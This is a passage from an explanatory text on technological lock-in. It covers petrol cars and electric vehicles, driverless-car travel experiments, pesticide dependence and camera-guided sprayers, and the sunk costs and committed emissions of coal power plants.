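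Housing changes more slowly than any of this. Once most families had cars, builders could put homes, shops and workplaces too far apart for walking, and too thinly spread for a frequent bus service. These suburbs and their roads make residents depend on cars, whatever fuel the cars use. Their dependence on petrol engines comes from filling stations and engine mechanics.

### Why research followed the engine

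By the time governments wanted cleaner cars, engineers had also built up decades of knowledge from improving the petrol engine, so an inventor could usually earn more by improving it further. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) built this into a model of an economy that can produce goods by clean or dirty methods.

Scientists in the model choose which of the two to work on. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so the same effort achieves more where the machines are already good. Scientists go where the profit is higher. If the chances of success are equal, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

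(p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

where the subscripts stand for clean and dirty. A is the average quality of the machines in each sector, L is the number of workers using them, and p is the price of what they produce. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on machines as opposed to labour.

The quality ratio favours whichever technology is ahead. So does the ratio of workers if the two products are substitutes, because labour moves to the more productive sector and gives its machines a larger market. The price ratio favours the backward technology, whose products are scarcer and dearer, but it is too weak to outweigh the other two. Apart from a small correction for research in the current period, the whole expression reduces to

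(A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

where ε measures how readily producers switch between clean and dirty inputs when their relative price changes. The two are substitutes when ε is above 1.

Suppose that α is one third, ε is 3, and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research. Every scientist therefore works on dirty machines, so the gap widens and clean research pays even less the next year. To reverse this, the government has to raise the profits from clean research by about 150%, but only temporarily. If clean machines now improve by 2% a year while dirty ones do not improve, the clean ones catch up after 35 years, and scientists then have no reason to go back. If the government instead waits ten years while dirty machines improve by 2% a year, the subsidy has to start at about 230% and last for about 45 years.

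Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax alongside the research subsidy because the tax reduces pollution now and the subsidy reduces it later. A high enough tax could redirect research on its own, but it would have to be higher than today's pollution justifies, so people would give up more consumption than necessary.

The conclusion that temporary measures are enough depends on clean inputs easily replacing dirty ones. If ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in the example, dirty production stops growing once research has moved to clean machines. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even then, and the policy has to be permanent. If ε is below 1, so that the economy needs both inputs, only an end to growth prevents disaster. An electric car is an excellent substitute for a petrol car if a commuter can charge it at home, but a poor one if there is no charger nearby,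 so building chargers may make a temporary subsidy more likely to work. The carbon tax may also have to last longer than the model implies, because carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than in its equations.

### Evidence from car patents

Two of the economists behind the model later worked with three others to test its main assumption on the car industry (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*). They counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which excluded most trivial ones. They found 6,419 clean inventions, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and 18,652 dirty ones, for internal combustion engines, between 1978 and 2005. The main analysis follows 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

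They used fuel prices, including tax, as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Because large car makers all sell in many of the same countries, the researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, averaging prices across countries and weighting them by where the firm had taken out patents before 1986. If a firm had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices counted for twice as much as German ones, before a further adjustment for the size of each economy. A rise in American fuel tax would therefore affect this firm more than one that had patented mainly in Japan.

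| If this rises by 10% | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| Firm's own stock of clean patents | +3.1% | no clear change |
| Firm's own stock of dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents where its inventors work | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents where its inventors work | −1.7% | +1.5% |

The middle row shows the lock-in most clearly. Experience with petrol engines helps a firm invent both clean and dirty technologies, but it raises dirty invention four times as much as clean invention. Most firms had far more experience with petrol engines, so most new research went into those engines too.

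The evidence for this persistence is stronger than the evidence for the effect of fuel prices. Aghion and colleagues used three statistical methods, and in all three, firms with more clean patents went on to file more of them, though the size of the effect varied almost threefold. Higher fuel prices clearly raised clean patenting in two of the methods but not in the third, which the researchers consider unsuitable for their data. When they used fuel taxes alone, which governments control, the effect was clear in only one method.

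The study also gives little support to the other half of the recommended policy, government research subsidies, which had no detectable effect on clean patents. The subsidies increased only what the researchers call "grey" patents, for petrol engines that use less fuel, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency. Subsidies for cleaner cars can therefore improve petrol engines instead of helping to replace them.

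Aghion and colleagues projected that the stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, but by 2020 if prices rose permanently by 40% worldwide. The same price rise has much less effect if firms cannot build on new knowledge, their own or each other's. Accumulated knowledge is an obstacle at first, but it speeds up the change once enough research has moved to clean technology.

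Fuel prices and customers' attitudes both influence research. Aghion also co-wrote a later study of 8,562 firms that patented between 1998 and 2012. It found that firms were more likely to develop clean technology where their customers cared more about the environment, especially if the firms faced strong competition.

### How electric cars came back

In 1996, Cowan and Hulten considered six ways out of the lock-in to petrol: a crisis in the old technology, regulation, a technical breakthrough, a change in taste, niche markets and new scientific results. They were fairly pessimistic about a quick change, but thought regulation might create enough niches for electric cars to begin benefiting from their own growth and become a visible part of the market.

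According to *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the International Energy Agency, people bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, or one in four new cars. This figure includes plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Worldwide sales of cars with only a combustion engine peaked in 2017, and the agency does not expect them to return to that level in any of its scenarios.

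Electric car sales still depend partly on government support. The Indian magazine Outlook Business (2026) reports that they fell 8% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of policy changes in China and the United States. China had brought back a 5% purchase tax and cut its payments to people who trade in an old car. Sales then rose by 35% in the second quarter, during an energy crisis that followed conflict in the Middle East. The IEA expects electric cars to make up 29% of car sales for the whole year (*Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets*, 2026).

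Regulation created the first niche. In 1990 California told large car makers that 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 would have to produce no exhaust emissions. It withdrew the deadline in 1996, but by then the rule had pushed companies to look for better batteries. *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) describes how General Motors and Toyota both pursued a rechargeable battery that a firm called Ovonic had developed for consumer electronics and found hard to adapt to cars. Much of the later progress also came from outside the car industry, as makers of phones and laptops paid for better lithium-ion batteries long before these were cheap enough for cars. An industry can therefore escape lock-in of its research more easily when another industry needs the same technology.

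Public research money alone was not enough. Dugoua and Dumas, two researchers writing for the London School of Economics, point out that governments also strongly supported hydrogen fuel-cell cars, yet these never reached significant scale. One likely reason is that fuel-cell cars need a new network of hydrogen stations, while battery cars can use the electricity grid, which they lacked in 1900.

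Electric cars still needed public chargers. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) examines sales in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017, including some that were getting their first charging stations. The results suggest that early chargers encourage people to buy electric cars, which makes further chargers worthwhile. Filling stations once produced the same kind of indirect network effect for petrol cars, and the results give some modern support to Taalbi and Nielsen's argument.

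China did the most to turn electric cars from a niche into a mass market. Its government began subsidising electric vehicles in 2009, and it later required car makers to earn credits by producing them. The IEA attributes their rapid spread there to strong competition, attractive prices and a growing choice of models. In 2025, electric cars made up more than half of Chinese car sales for the first time. China also produced over 80% of the world's battery cells that year, according to Electrek, a news site on electric transport. Few Chinese companies were leaders in petrol engines, so they had less to lose than their foreign rivals and, in the terms of the patent study, little dirty knowledge to build on. BYD, now one of the largest makers of electric cars, started out making batteries.

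The effects of these causes are hard to separate, since subsidies increased battery production, which made batteries cheaper. Together, the causes look much like the temporary push in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The fall in sales early in 2026 suggests that some large markets still need that push.

### The engine is easier to leave than the car

About 5% of the world's cars were electric at the end of 2025. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that a new petrol car takes about 20 years to disappear from the roads, so most of the fleet will burn petrol for many years even if sales change quickly. That delay comes from slow replacement rather than lock-in. If lock-in is judged by what owners buy when their old car fails, the petrol engine's hold is weakening. The IEA expects electric cars to reach around half of sales by 2035.

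But almost all of these buyers replace one car with another. Electric cars have spread partly because they fit existing roads, parking spaces and suburbs. They cut exhaust emissions but do not shorten journeys. They may weaken the financial link between driving and road building, since their owners pay no petrol tax, but governments can replace that tax with a charge on distance or on the vehicle.

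Driverless cars may well strengthen the lock-in to car travel. They use machine learning, in which a computer program learns from many examples, to recognise other road users and predict their movements. If people can work or sleep instead of driving, they may accept longer journeys, which is a version of the rebound effect. They can also send the car somewhere without them.

Partly automated cars already seem to have some of this effect. Route Fifty's *Driverless Cars Won’t Be Good for the Environment* (2022) describes interviews with 36 drivers of these cars, who generally said they were more willing to sit in traffic and made more long trips. But they were recalling their own behaviour, and people who like long drives may be more likely to buy such a car.

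### A free driver for a week

Researchers used to study fully driverless cars by asking people how they would travel if they had one. Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends* recounts that Harb, a transport researcher, was dissatisfied with these surveys because people had to imagine a life they had never tried. Harb and colleagues instead gave people a free chauffeur, who could drive them around or run errands with the car while they stayed at home.

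*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* describes the researchers' first trial. Thirteen people in the San Francisco Bay Area, including young adults, families and retired people, had 60 hours of chauffeur service within seven days. The researchers tracked their travel during that week and the weeks before and after. The cars covered considerably more miles in the chauffeur week, with more long trips, more evening trips and a good deal of driving with only the chauffeur inside.

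A larger experiment followed in Sacramento in late 2019 and early 2020, with 43 households. According to *Glimpse of the Future*, the researchers recruited them from an existing travel survey and chose them to differ in how much they drove, where they lived and how they preferred to travel. Most had the chauffeur for one week, and nine had longer. On average, their cars travelled 60% farther, and they walked, cycled and used public transport much less.

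More than half of the extra distance was empty running, with nobody from the household in the car. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* reports that the number of trips rose by 25% and that 85% of the added trips were empty. If a household's cars used to travel 100 miles a week, they would travel 160 with a chauffeur, more than 30 of them empty. People made only about 4% more trips, so any extra distance with passengers came mostly from longer journeys and from journeys they used to make without a car.

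An increase of this size could undo much of the benefit of electric cars. If an electric car causes half the emissions of a petrol car per mile, a household that switches cuts its driving emissions by 50%. If the household then drives 60% further, the cut is only 20%.

The 60% figure could be too high or too low for driverless cars. It may be too high because the chauffeur was free and a novelty, households may have saved up errands for that week, and a human driver can do things that a driverless car cannot, such as going into a shop to collect an order. It may be too low because one week is too short to change where people live. If driverless cars lead people to live further from work, the lasting effect could be larger than the experiment found, and new suburbs would make it last for decades. The distance also rose most among households with mobility barriers, such as people who find it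 hard to drive themselves, and the extra travel benefits them.

### Shared driverless cars

These experiments imitated a driverless car owned by one household. The driverless cars now carrying the public are mostly robotaxis, which passengers hire by the ride. Waymo, an American operator, gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, which is a lot for a new service but a tiny part of American car travel.

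Robotaxis could reduce car ownership by letting people pay for each trip instead of buying a vehicle. A household that owns a car has already spent most of the money, so another trip costs little more than the fuel, and the bus rarely looks cheaper. A robotaxi fare includes a share of the cost of the vehicle and its maintenance as well as the energy. If robotaxis became cheap and reliable enough for people to sell their cars, those people would compare the full price of each trip with that of walking, cycling or taking public transport. One taxi can also serve many households in a day, so cities would need fewer parking spaces and could put homes and shops closer together.

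Fewer cars could still mean more driving. Suppose ten households that each drive 30 miles a day, or 300 miles in total, replace their cars with robotaxis. If the taxis drive one empty mile for every two miles with a passenger, the same journeys take 450 miles. The households would have to travel a third less to bring the total back to 300. If two households shared every ride, the total would fall to 225 miles, but strangers would have to agree to travel together. Robotaxi operators have a reason to limit empty miles, which earn them nothing, but the owner of a private driverless car may find that sending it home costs less than parking.

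The outcome also depends on which journeys robotaxis replace. Some customers who would otherwise have driven may eventually sell a car, but those who would otherwise have taken the bus add to traffic and deprive the bus company of fares. If the company loses enough passengers, it runs fewer buses, and more of the people who still depend on them then have to get a car.

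## Chemical pest control on farms

Farmers who spray insecticide can make it harder for neighbours who don't spray to control pests, because the spray also kills the insects that eat pests. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) treats this as one of several causes of lock-in, and seeks to explain why spraying was still the dominant method of pest control although many people thought it worse than its main rival.

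### Two ways to control pests

Under routine spraying, a farmer applies fixed doses of pesticide on a set schedule and aims to kill every pest. Under the rival method, integrated pest management, the farmer aims only to keep pests too scarce to do serious damage. Crop rotation starves pests that live on a single crop, and natural enemies such as ladybirds and parasitic wasps kill many of the rest. The farmer or a hired scout regularly counts the insects in the field, and the farmer sprays only if the expected damage exceeds the cost of treatment. If pests are likely to destroy $30 worth of crop per hectare and spraying costs $40, the farmer does not spray.

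Chemical control and integrated pest management overlap in practice. Grist's *For farmers, using pesticides is a lot like picking the wrong smartphone* reports that the vast majority of American farmers practise integrated pest management at its most basic level, by scouting for insects and working out whether spraying will pay. Crop rotation and late planting are also compatible with chemicals. The methods conflict mainly where a farmer relies on pests' natural enemies, so lock-in is probably strongest there.

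### How chemicals got ahead

The synthetic pesticides of the 1940s, such as DDT, gained an early lead over other methods because they killed whole groups of insects. *History of agricultural chemicals*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, calls them "spectacularly effective" compared with earlier products. Farmers could watch the pests die, whereas the effect of parasitic wasps is hard to see. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, applied Cowan and Gunby's argument to tomato growing in Ghana. Farmers there took up pesticides partly because the results were so visible and partly because subsidies made the chemicals cheap. As they learned which product to use on which crop, they lost much of their knowledge of other methods.

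Research also favoured chemicals, so, as with petrol engines, the leading technology received most of the improvements. Cowan and Gunby cite a 1987 estimate that research and development on chemicals had cost about five times as much as on biological control, though this doesn't show which kind of research achieved more per dollar. The difference in spending has a commercial reason. A company can sell the same insecticide in Texas and Sudan, but an integrated programme has to suit the local crop, climate and pests, and nobody can easily charge for the advice to plant two weeks later. Some biological methods do work in many places. After scientists found that a small wasp controlled the woolly apple aphid in North America, more than 25 other countries successfully introduced it.

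### Why a farmer cannot easily switch alone

The network effect in chemical pest control depends on what neighbouring farmers do, whereas most network effects depend on how many people use a technology. Spray drifts across farm boundaries, and pests' natural enemies fly into treated fields and die. Neighbours who grow the same crop every year also leave these insects with nowhere to live between seasons.

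Suppose ten farms share a valley. A farm that sprays earns 100 a year, whatever its neighbours do. A farm that stops earns 60 if all its neighbours spray, plus 8 for each neighbour that has also stopped. A farmer who stops alone earns 40 less a year. If all ten stop, each has nine such neighbours and earns 132. At least six have to stop together to earn as much as they would by spraying. Farms in the next valley make no difference, so a group of nearby farms can stop without losing income, even if the rest of the country still sprays. Wolff and Recke therefore advise starting with farmers whose plots lie close together.

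Even a group of farmers has to get through some bad years while the pests' natural enemies recover and the farmers learn to judge when to spray. Whether they can afford to may depend on the interest rate. For example, a farmer might borrow to cover a loss of 40 in each of the first two years and then gain 15 a year. At 5% interest, the farmer would owe 82 after two years and pay it off within another seven. At 25%, the debt would be 90 and the yearly interest of 22.50 would exceed the gain, so the farmer would never pay it off. Wolff and Recke name high interest rates as one reason farmers in developing countries keep using chemicals.

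Crops grown in rotation can also be hard to sell. With a four-year rotation, Ghana's tomato growers would have to find buyers for at least three other crops, but each region is known for one crop and its traders specialise in it.

### The pesticide treadmill

Spraying also changes the field itself, in a cycle known as the pesticide treadmill, which starts with resistance. Suppose one insect in a million can survive a spray that kills 99% of the others. After one treatment, about one survivor in 10,000 is resistant. After a second it is one in 100, and after a third about half, provided no insects arrive from elsewhere and all survivors breed equally well. *Can we resolve the pesticide quandary with eco-efficiency metrics?* (Kreick and Magarey, 2025) reports that more than 500 species of insects and related animals have evolved resistance to at least one insecticide.

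Spraying also kills the pests' natural enemies, which tend to recover more slowly because they need pests to eat. The pests return in larger numbers, and insects once too rare to matter become pests too. The farmer responds by spraying more often, raising the dose or adding another chemical, which makes both problems worse. *Neonicotinoids in global agriculture* (Bakker, van der Werf and colleagues, 2020) describes how cotton growers on a large irrigation scheme in Sudan went from one spray a season in 1960 to eight in 1980, as the whitefly turned from a minor pest into a major one.

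The pesticide treadmill is an unusual biological form of increasing returns, because spraying becomes less profitable with use but the alternative declines faster. Suppose a farm can earn 100 by spraying or 95 by relying on a healthy population of the pests' natural enemies. After ten years of spraying, resistance has reduced the income from spraying to 90, and the loss of natural enemies has reduced the income from relying on them to 60. The advantage of spraying has grown from 5 to 30, even though the farmer is poorer.

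Insecticides, unlike keyboard layouts, become less effective with use because pests develop resistance. Lock-in to insecticides can therefore end in a crisis unless chemists develop replacements in time. They did so repeatedly for American cotton. The National Cotton Council, an industry body, counts seven classes of insecticide developed for the crop, each "phenomenally effective upon introduction". Pests later became resistant to four of them. Chemists have developed new herbicides more slowly, introducing only a few new types in the past three decades, while weeds have adapted to 23 of the 26 ways herbicides kill them.

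Some scientists understood the danger early. The oldest account that Bakker and colleagues cite is a 1951 article on Californian citrus, written when Sudan's cotton growers still sprayed at most once a season. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the later crises therefore look more like avoidable errors than QWERTY does, although the farmers and officials concerned may never have seen the article, which appeared in a scientific journal.

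### What made growers switch

Israel's citrus growers used biological control, abandoned it and later returned to it. In the 1940s and 1950s they relied on imported parasites and predators, with small amounts of selective insecticide. *Biological and integrated control of citrus pests in Israel* (Rosen, 1967) describes how one such parasite controlled the Florida red scale in the main growing areas. In the 1960s several new pests arrived, and insecticide drifting from nearby cotton fields killed the beneficial insects. The growers began to spray regularly, after which they could no longer rely on natural enemies.

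Grist, drawing on Cowan and Gunby, recounts how citrus growers returned to biological control by the mid-1970s. The government banned aircraft from spraying non-selective pesticides within 200 metres of a citrus grove, and it trained farmers. The industry found new parasites and adopted a machine that washed insects off the picked fruit. The 200-metre rule protected the groves from neighbours' spraying without requiring cotton growers to give up pesticides. The citrus growers also had the advantage, which most farmers lack, of having used biological control before.

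Cowan and Gunby's other main case, Texas cotton, allows a comparison between regions. Insects there had developed resistance to the main insecticides by the mid-1950s, and stronger chemicals later failed too. On the High Plains, growers agreed on a later, shared planting date, which limited the need for insecticide. In most of the rest of the state, the government helped with training, and a law required everyone to keep to a short growing season. In the far western Trans-Pecos region, nobody coordinated the change. Most growers kept spraying because they found the alternative complicated and doubted that it would work.

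The regions also differed in their pests, so this may be weaker evidence that coordination matters than it appears. The National Cotton Council notes that the boll weevil, the beetle that did most to shape cotton growing in Texas, never became established on the High Plains, so growers there may have had an easier problem.

Bakker and colleagues describe four more cases:

| Crop | The crisis | What broke the cycle | What followed |
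|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, Sudan | Eight sprays a season, and cotton no longer paid | A ban on DDT and on contracts that let chemical companies run pest control; insurance for growers who tried the new methods | Three sprays a season with no loss of yield |
| Cotton, Nicaragua | Up to 28 sprays a year, while yields fell by 15–30% | A national programme of training and demonstration fields | 30% less pesticide, then a relapse and a second programme in 1982 |
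| Bananas, Costa Rica | Heavy losses despite heavy spraying | A complete ban on insecticides in 1973 | Insect pests nearly disappeared within two years |
| Rice, Indonesia | A large outbreak of planthoppers in 1986 | A ban on 57 pesticides, an end to subsidies and training for about 1.5 million farmers | A large fall in insecticide use, then a relapse after the financial crisis of 1997–98 |

In all these cases, growers changed course only after chemicals had failed them badly. Sudan's insurance scheme protected early adopters in bad years by paying for crops they lost to pests. The results suggest that much of the earlier spraying had achieved little. But Bakker and colleagues included only cases with a documented escape, so their sample cannot show how often growers stay trapped. The relapses in Nicaragua and Indonesia show that keeping pesticide use low can depend on a continuing supply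 of trained advisers.

### Sellers' advice and buyers' standards

Chemical companies and lenders also influence how farmers control pests. In Costa Rica, chemical companies were the main source of advice on banana pests from 1950 to 1980, and when an insecticide stopped working they recommended another. In Nicaragua, banks specified the type of chemical and the number of sprays in their loan contracts with cotton growers. Cowan and Gunby also report that users of integrated pest management often struggled to get loans for it. A lender may know what yield to expect from a standard spraying programme, but would find it hard to estimate the value of wasps that control pests.

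Buyers also demand unblemished fruit, which gives growers a reason to spray against insects that harm only its appearance. *A Case History* (Rössler and Rosen, 1990) lists the treatment of cosmetic damage after harvest among the methods of Israel's citrus programme, alongside biological control and selective pesticides.

More recently, seed companies have made the choice for many farmers. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that a plant absorbs from a coating on its seed. By 2011, American farmers were planting coated seed on an area equal to 57% of their maize, soybean and cotton land, often without checking whether they had a pest problem. Bakker and colleagues cite studies that found negligible gains in soybean yields. They also report that farmers can struggle to find uncoated seed. This is stronger evidence of institutional lock-in than the older cases, because the practice persisted even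 where it brought farmers little measurable benefit.

### Attempts to cut pesticide use

In 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, largely to protect bees and other wildlife. Several member states had already sought emergency permits to keep using neonicotinoids despite earlier restrictions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader law to halve the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030, but the European Parliament rejected it in November 2023, and the Commission withdrew it in 2024 amid farmers' protests.

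France's national programme, Ecophyto, also failed to reduce the use of synthetic chemicals. *Fruit production without synthetic chemical inputs* (2024) attributes this mainly to the programme's focus on farming practices, which left out farmers' ties to the rest of the food industry. That explanation fits the evidence on advice, loans and fruit standards. In the United States, government auditors reported in 2001 that integrated pest management programmes lacked clear measures and had not consistently reduced the risk from pesticides. Kreick and Magarey think this report helped to weaken federal support. They propose scoring farms by dividing crop output by the total toxicity of the pesticides applied, because some pesticides can do far more harm per kilogram than others.

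A sudden ban is also risky. When Sri Lanka prohibited almost all agricultural chemicals, crops failed and food ran short. The ban covered fertilisers as well as pesticides, so it is weak evidence about integrated pest management, which still allows some spraying.

### Cameras that find single weeds

Machine learning is used in pest control mainly for weeding. Farmers usually spray herbicide over a whole field, including the bare soil between weeds. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) describes a newer kind of sprayer with forward-facing cameras along its boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles. A computer program trained on pictures of plants detects the weeds and opens only the nozzles passing over them. Farmers can buy a new sprayer or fit the equipment to some existing ones.

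University trials of See & Spray, a system made by the American manufacturer John Deere, have found substantial herbicide savings. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2024) found that it saved 28–62% of the herbicide sprayed after the crop had come up, and that with the right settings it controlled weeds about as well as ordinary spraying. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) reports a reduction of 43–59% in a three-year trial in Arkansas. Deere's own average for 2025, reported by the Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network as about 50%, agrees with these results. The Swiss maker Ecorobotix advertises savings of "up to 95%" in *Sugar beet*, but that figure describes the best case rather than the average.

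These percentages overstate the saving in total herbicide. Many farmers also treat the whole field with a herbicide that acts in the soil to stop weeds from growing. If a farmer uses equal amounts of both kinds, halving one reduces the total by only a quarter. Part of the benefit may also come from better herbicide choices rather than the cameras. After trials of another system in American maize and soybeans, researchers recommended two-tank sprayers, which can apply both kinds at once. But according to the Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026), they added that growers with an ordinary sprayer would still benefit from some of the same herbicide programmes if they drove across the field twice.

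The largest savings can also be short-lived. A farmer can make the system less sensitive, so it sprays less but misses more weeds. In the Arkansas trial, the low setting increased the number of weed seeds in the soil by 280% a year, which means more weeds to spray in later seasons. A study of 75 fields in Pennsylvania used the lowest setting, and the farmers accepted that some weeds would escape. Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns* reports that the savings there were greater in larger fields, so the technology may suit large farms best.

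### Less herbicide or a longer life for spraying

The case for these sprayers is that they reduce chemical use now. They also avoid the difficulty that kept the Trans-Pecos cotton growers spraying. A farmer can switch without waiting for neighbours and sees the saving in the first season. The sprayer fits the system that farmers already have, as an electric car fits existing roads.

For the same reason, it may help that system to last. Cheaper spraying makes crop rotation and mechanical weeding less attractive. The treadmill can also continue, because the weeds still receive herbicide even if the soil around them does not, so resistant weeds still have an advantage. The loss of natural enemies matters less here than in Cowan and Gunby's cases, which mostly concerned insects.

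A camera-guided sprayer can also make its owner dependent on the manufacturer. Ecorobotix, for example, releases its recognition programs crop by crop. AgriTechTomorrow's *Ecorobotix opens the door to Ultra-High Precision (UHP) treatment in vegetable farming* (2025) lists carrots, lettuce, onions, sugar beet and several others for one new feature, with more programs planned for 2026. A grower who wants to try a crop not on the list has to wait for the company or go back to older methods. If the company also keeps pictures from its customers' fields to improve its programs, new rivals will find them harder to match each season.

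*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes a case study of agriculture based on two interviews. One interviewee, a specialist in food and water policy, feared that farmers could become locked into relying on AI and suffer if they lost access to it. The specialist also saw a risk of unsustainable overproduction as a rebound effect, and thought that small farmers' less common crops might be missing from the data used to train the models. The other interviewee worked on biodiversity data, so the warning about dependence is one expert's opinion. Schön and colleagues offer the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence of how common a problem is.

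The worry about lost skills has a precedent. The Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of agricultural knowledge, linked reliance on pesticides to a decline in farmers' understanding of crops and insects. Farmers who leave field inspection to a machine may find it harder to stop using the machine.

Machine learning can also support alternatives to spraying. The same kind of camera that guides a sprayer can guide a hoe. *A comparative applied analysis of six robotic-assisted weeding systems in sugar beets* (2025) describes field trials of hoeing between and within the rows, alongside sprayers that treat single spots or narrow bands. Programs that recognise and count insects could also take over some of the scouting, which Wolff and Recke consider one of the hardest parts of integrated pest management. That would make it easier for farmers to stop routine spraying. Companies that profit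 from selling chemicals have less reason to develop such tools, so public research funding may matter more here than it did for camera-guided sprayers.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to compare farms that buy these sprayers with similar farms that do not. They would need to measure all the herbicide used, including the kind that acts in the soil, and weight it by toxicity. They would also have to count weed seeds, test weeds for resistance and record whether farmers rotate their crops more or less often. A lasting fall in the weighted total, with no decline in rotation or hoeing, would support the hopeful reading. If the savings shrank as weeds multiplied, or farmers gave up other methods, the sprayers would be prolonging the lock-in. When the first machines wore out, researchers could assess dependence on the supplier by checking whether farmers could take their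 field records to another maker and still get good results. The Arkansas trial lasted three years, which may be too short to detect such changes, since growers in Sudan took twenty years to go from one spray a season to eight.

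## Coal power plants

A company that builds a coal power plant makes a choice for several decades. It spends much of the money before the plant produces any electricity and can't get that money back by closing the plant. But owners have closed many coal plants, including all of those in Britain, so sunk costs alone can't explain why the others still run.

### What it takes to displace a built plant

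Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh), roughly the amount 35 American homes use in a day. Of this, $50 repays the cost of construction and $30 pays for fuel, wages and upkeep. Electricity from a new clean plant costs $60 per MWh in total. A company that has built neither compares $80 with $60 and chooses the clean plant, even if it pays nothing for its pollution. If the coal plant already exists, its owner compares $30 with $60 and keeps it.

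A government can reverse that decision by charging for carbon dioxide. The charge has to be at least

carbon price = (full cost of replacement − running cost of coal plant) / (coal plant's emissions − replacement's emissions)

with costs and emissions both measured per MWh. If the coal plant emits one tonne per MWh and the replacement none, the price is (60 − 30)/(1 − 0), or $30 a tonne. The clean plant needed no help before construction and now needs $30 a tonne, although neither technology has changed.

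The answer varies a good deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Carbon price needed, per tonne |
|---|---|
| Original example | $30 |
| The clean plant's full cost falls to $45 | $15 |
| The clean plant also needs $10 of storage or backup | $40 |
| The coal plant's running cost rises to $50 | $10 |
| An idle gas plant replaces it, with a running cost of $45 and emissions of 0.4 tonnes | $25 |

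Coal plants often cost more to run as they age because they need major repairs, which the owner has not yet paid for. A 500-megawatt plant that runs at half its capacity produces about 2.2 million MWh a year. If it needs a $220 million overhaul to run for another five years, the repair adds about $20 to the cost of each MWh, ignoring interest. Sunk costs therefore protect a plant from replacement most when it is new and in good condition. Switching to the gas plant in the last row is cheap because its construction cost is also sunk.

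A stranded asset is equipment that its owner retires or idles before it has earned back its cost or its expected profit. In the example, the owner starts to lose money well before closure. If competition from clean plants holds the price of electricity at $60, the coal plant earns only $30 per MWh towards repayment, instead of the $50 its builder expected. A rising carbon price then takes away the remaining $30. If the plant produces 5 million MWh a year and closes 20 years early, the owner misses $5 billion in planned repayments.

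That loss gives the owner a reason to resist closure, but it does not give society a reason to keep the plant running, because the construction money is gone either way. Much of the politics of coal is about whether shareholders, customers or taxpayers bear the loss.

### Committed emissions

Committed emissions are the future emissions to be expected if existing equipment runs for its normal life. For a power plant they are

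capacity × hours in a year × capacity factor × emission rate × remaining life

where the capacity factor is the plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.

The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan has a capacity of 1,420 megawatts. Figures in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22*, one of a series of federal orders to keep the plant open, put its average output at about 520,670 MWh a month from June to December 2025. That is a capacity factor of 50%. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close it in May 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life. At an assumed one tonne per MWh, the emissions for those 15 years are

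1,420 × 8,760 × 0.5 × 1 × 15 = 93 million tonnes.

In *Future CO2 emissions and climate change from existing energy infrastructure* (2010), the climate scientist Steven Davis and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the whole world, including vehicles and buildings as well as power plants. They estimated that existing equipment would emit 496 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of carbon dioxide between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 Gt. This would warm the world to about 1.3°C above its pre-industrial temperature. The result was fairly encouraging, because most of the danger came from equipment that nobody had yet built.

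The width of the range comes largely from assumptions about how long equipment lasts. Davis and Robert Socolow later estimated the committed emissions of the power plants that existed in 2012:

| Assumed life of a plant | Committed emissions |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 98 Gt |
| 40 years | 307 Gt |
| 60 years | 578 Gt |

Tripling the assumed life of a plant raises the total almost sixfold, because assuming a shorter life also excludes every plant already older than that. For example, if plants last 20 years, four equal plants aged 5, 15, 25 and 35 have 20 years left between them, all from the two youngest. If plants last 60 years, the same four have 160 years left.

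Assuming that plants run for 40 years, the world's committed emissions had been growing by about 4% a year. UC Irvine's *Existing power plants will spew 300 billion more tons of carbon dioxide* attributes about two-thirds of the total to coal. China's plants accounted for 42% of the total, America's for 11%, Europe's for 9% and India's for 8%. The share from gas had risen from 15% in 1980 to 27% in 2012. Companies are now building more gas plants for data centres.

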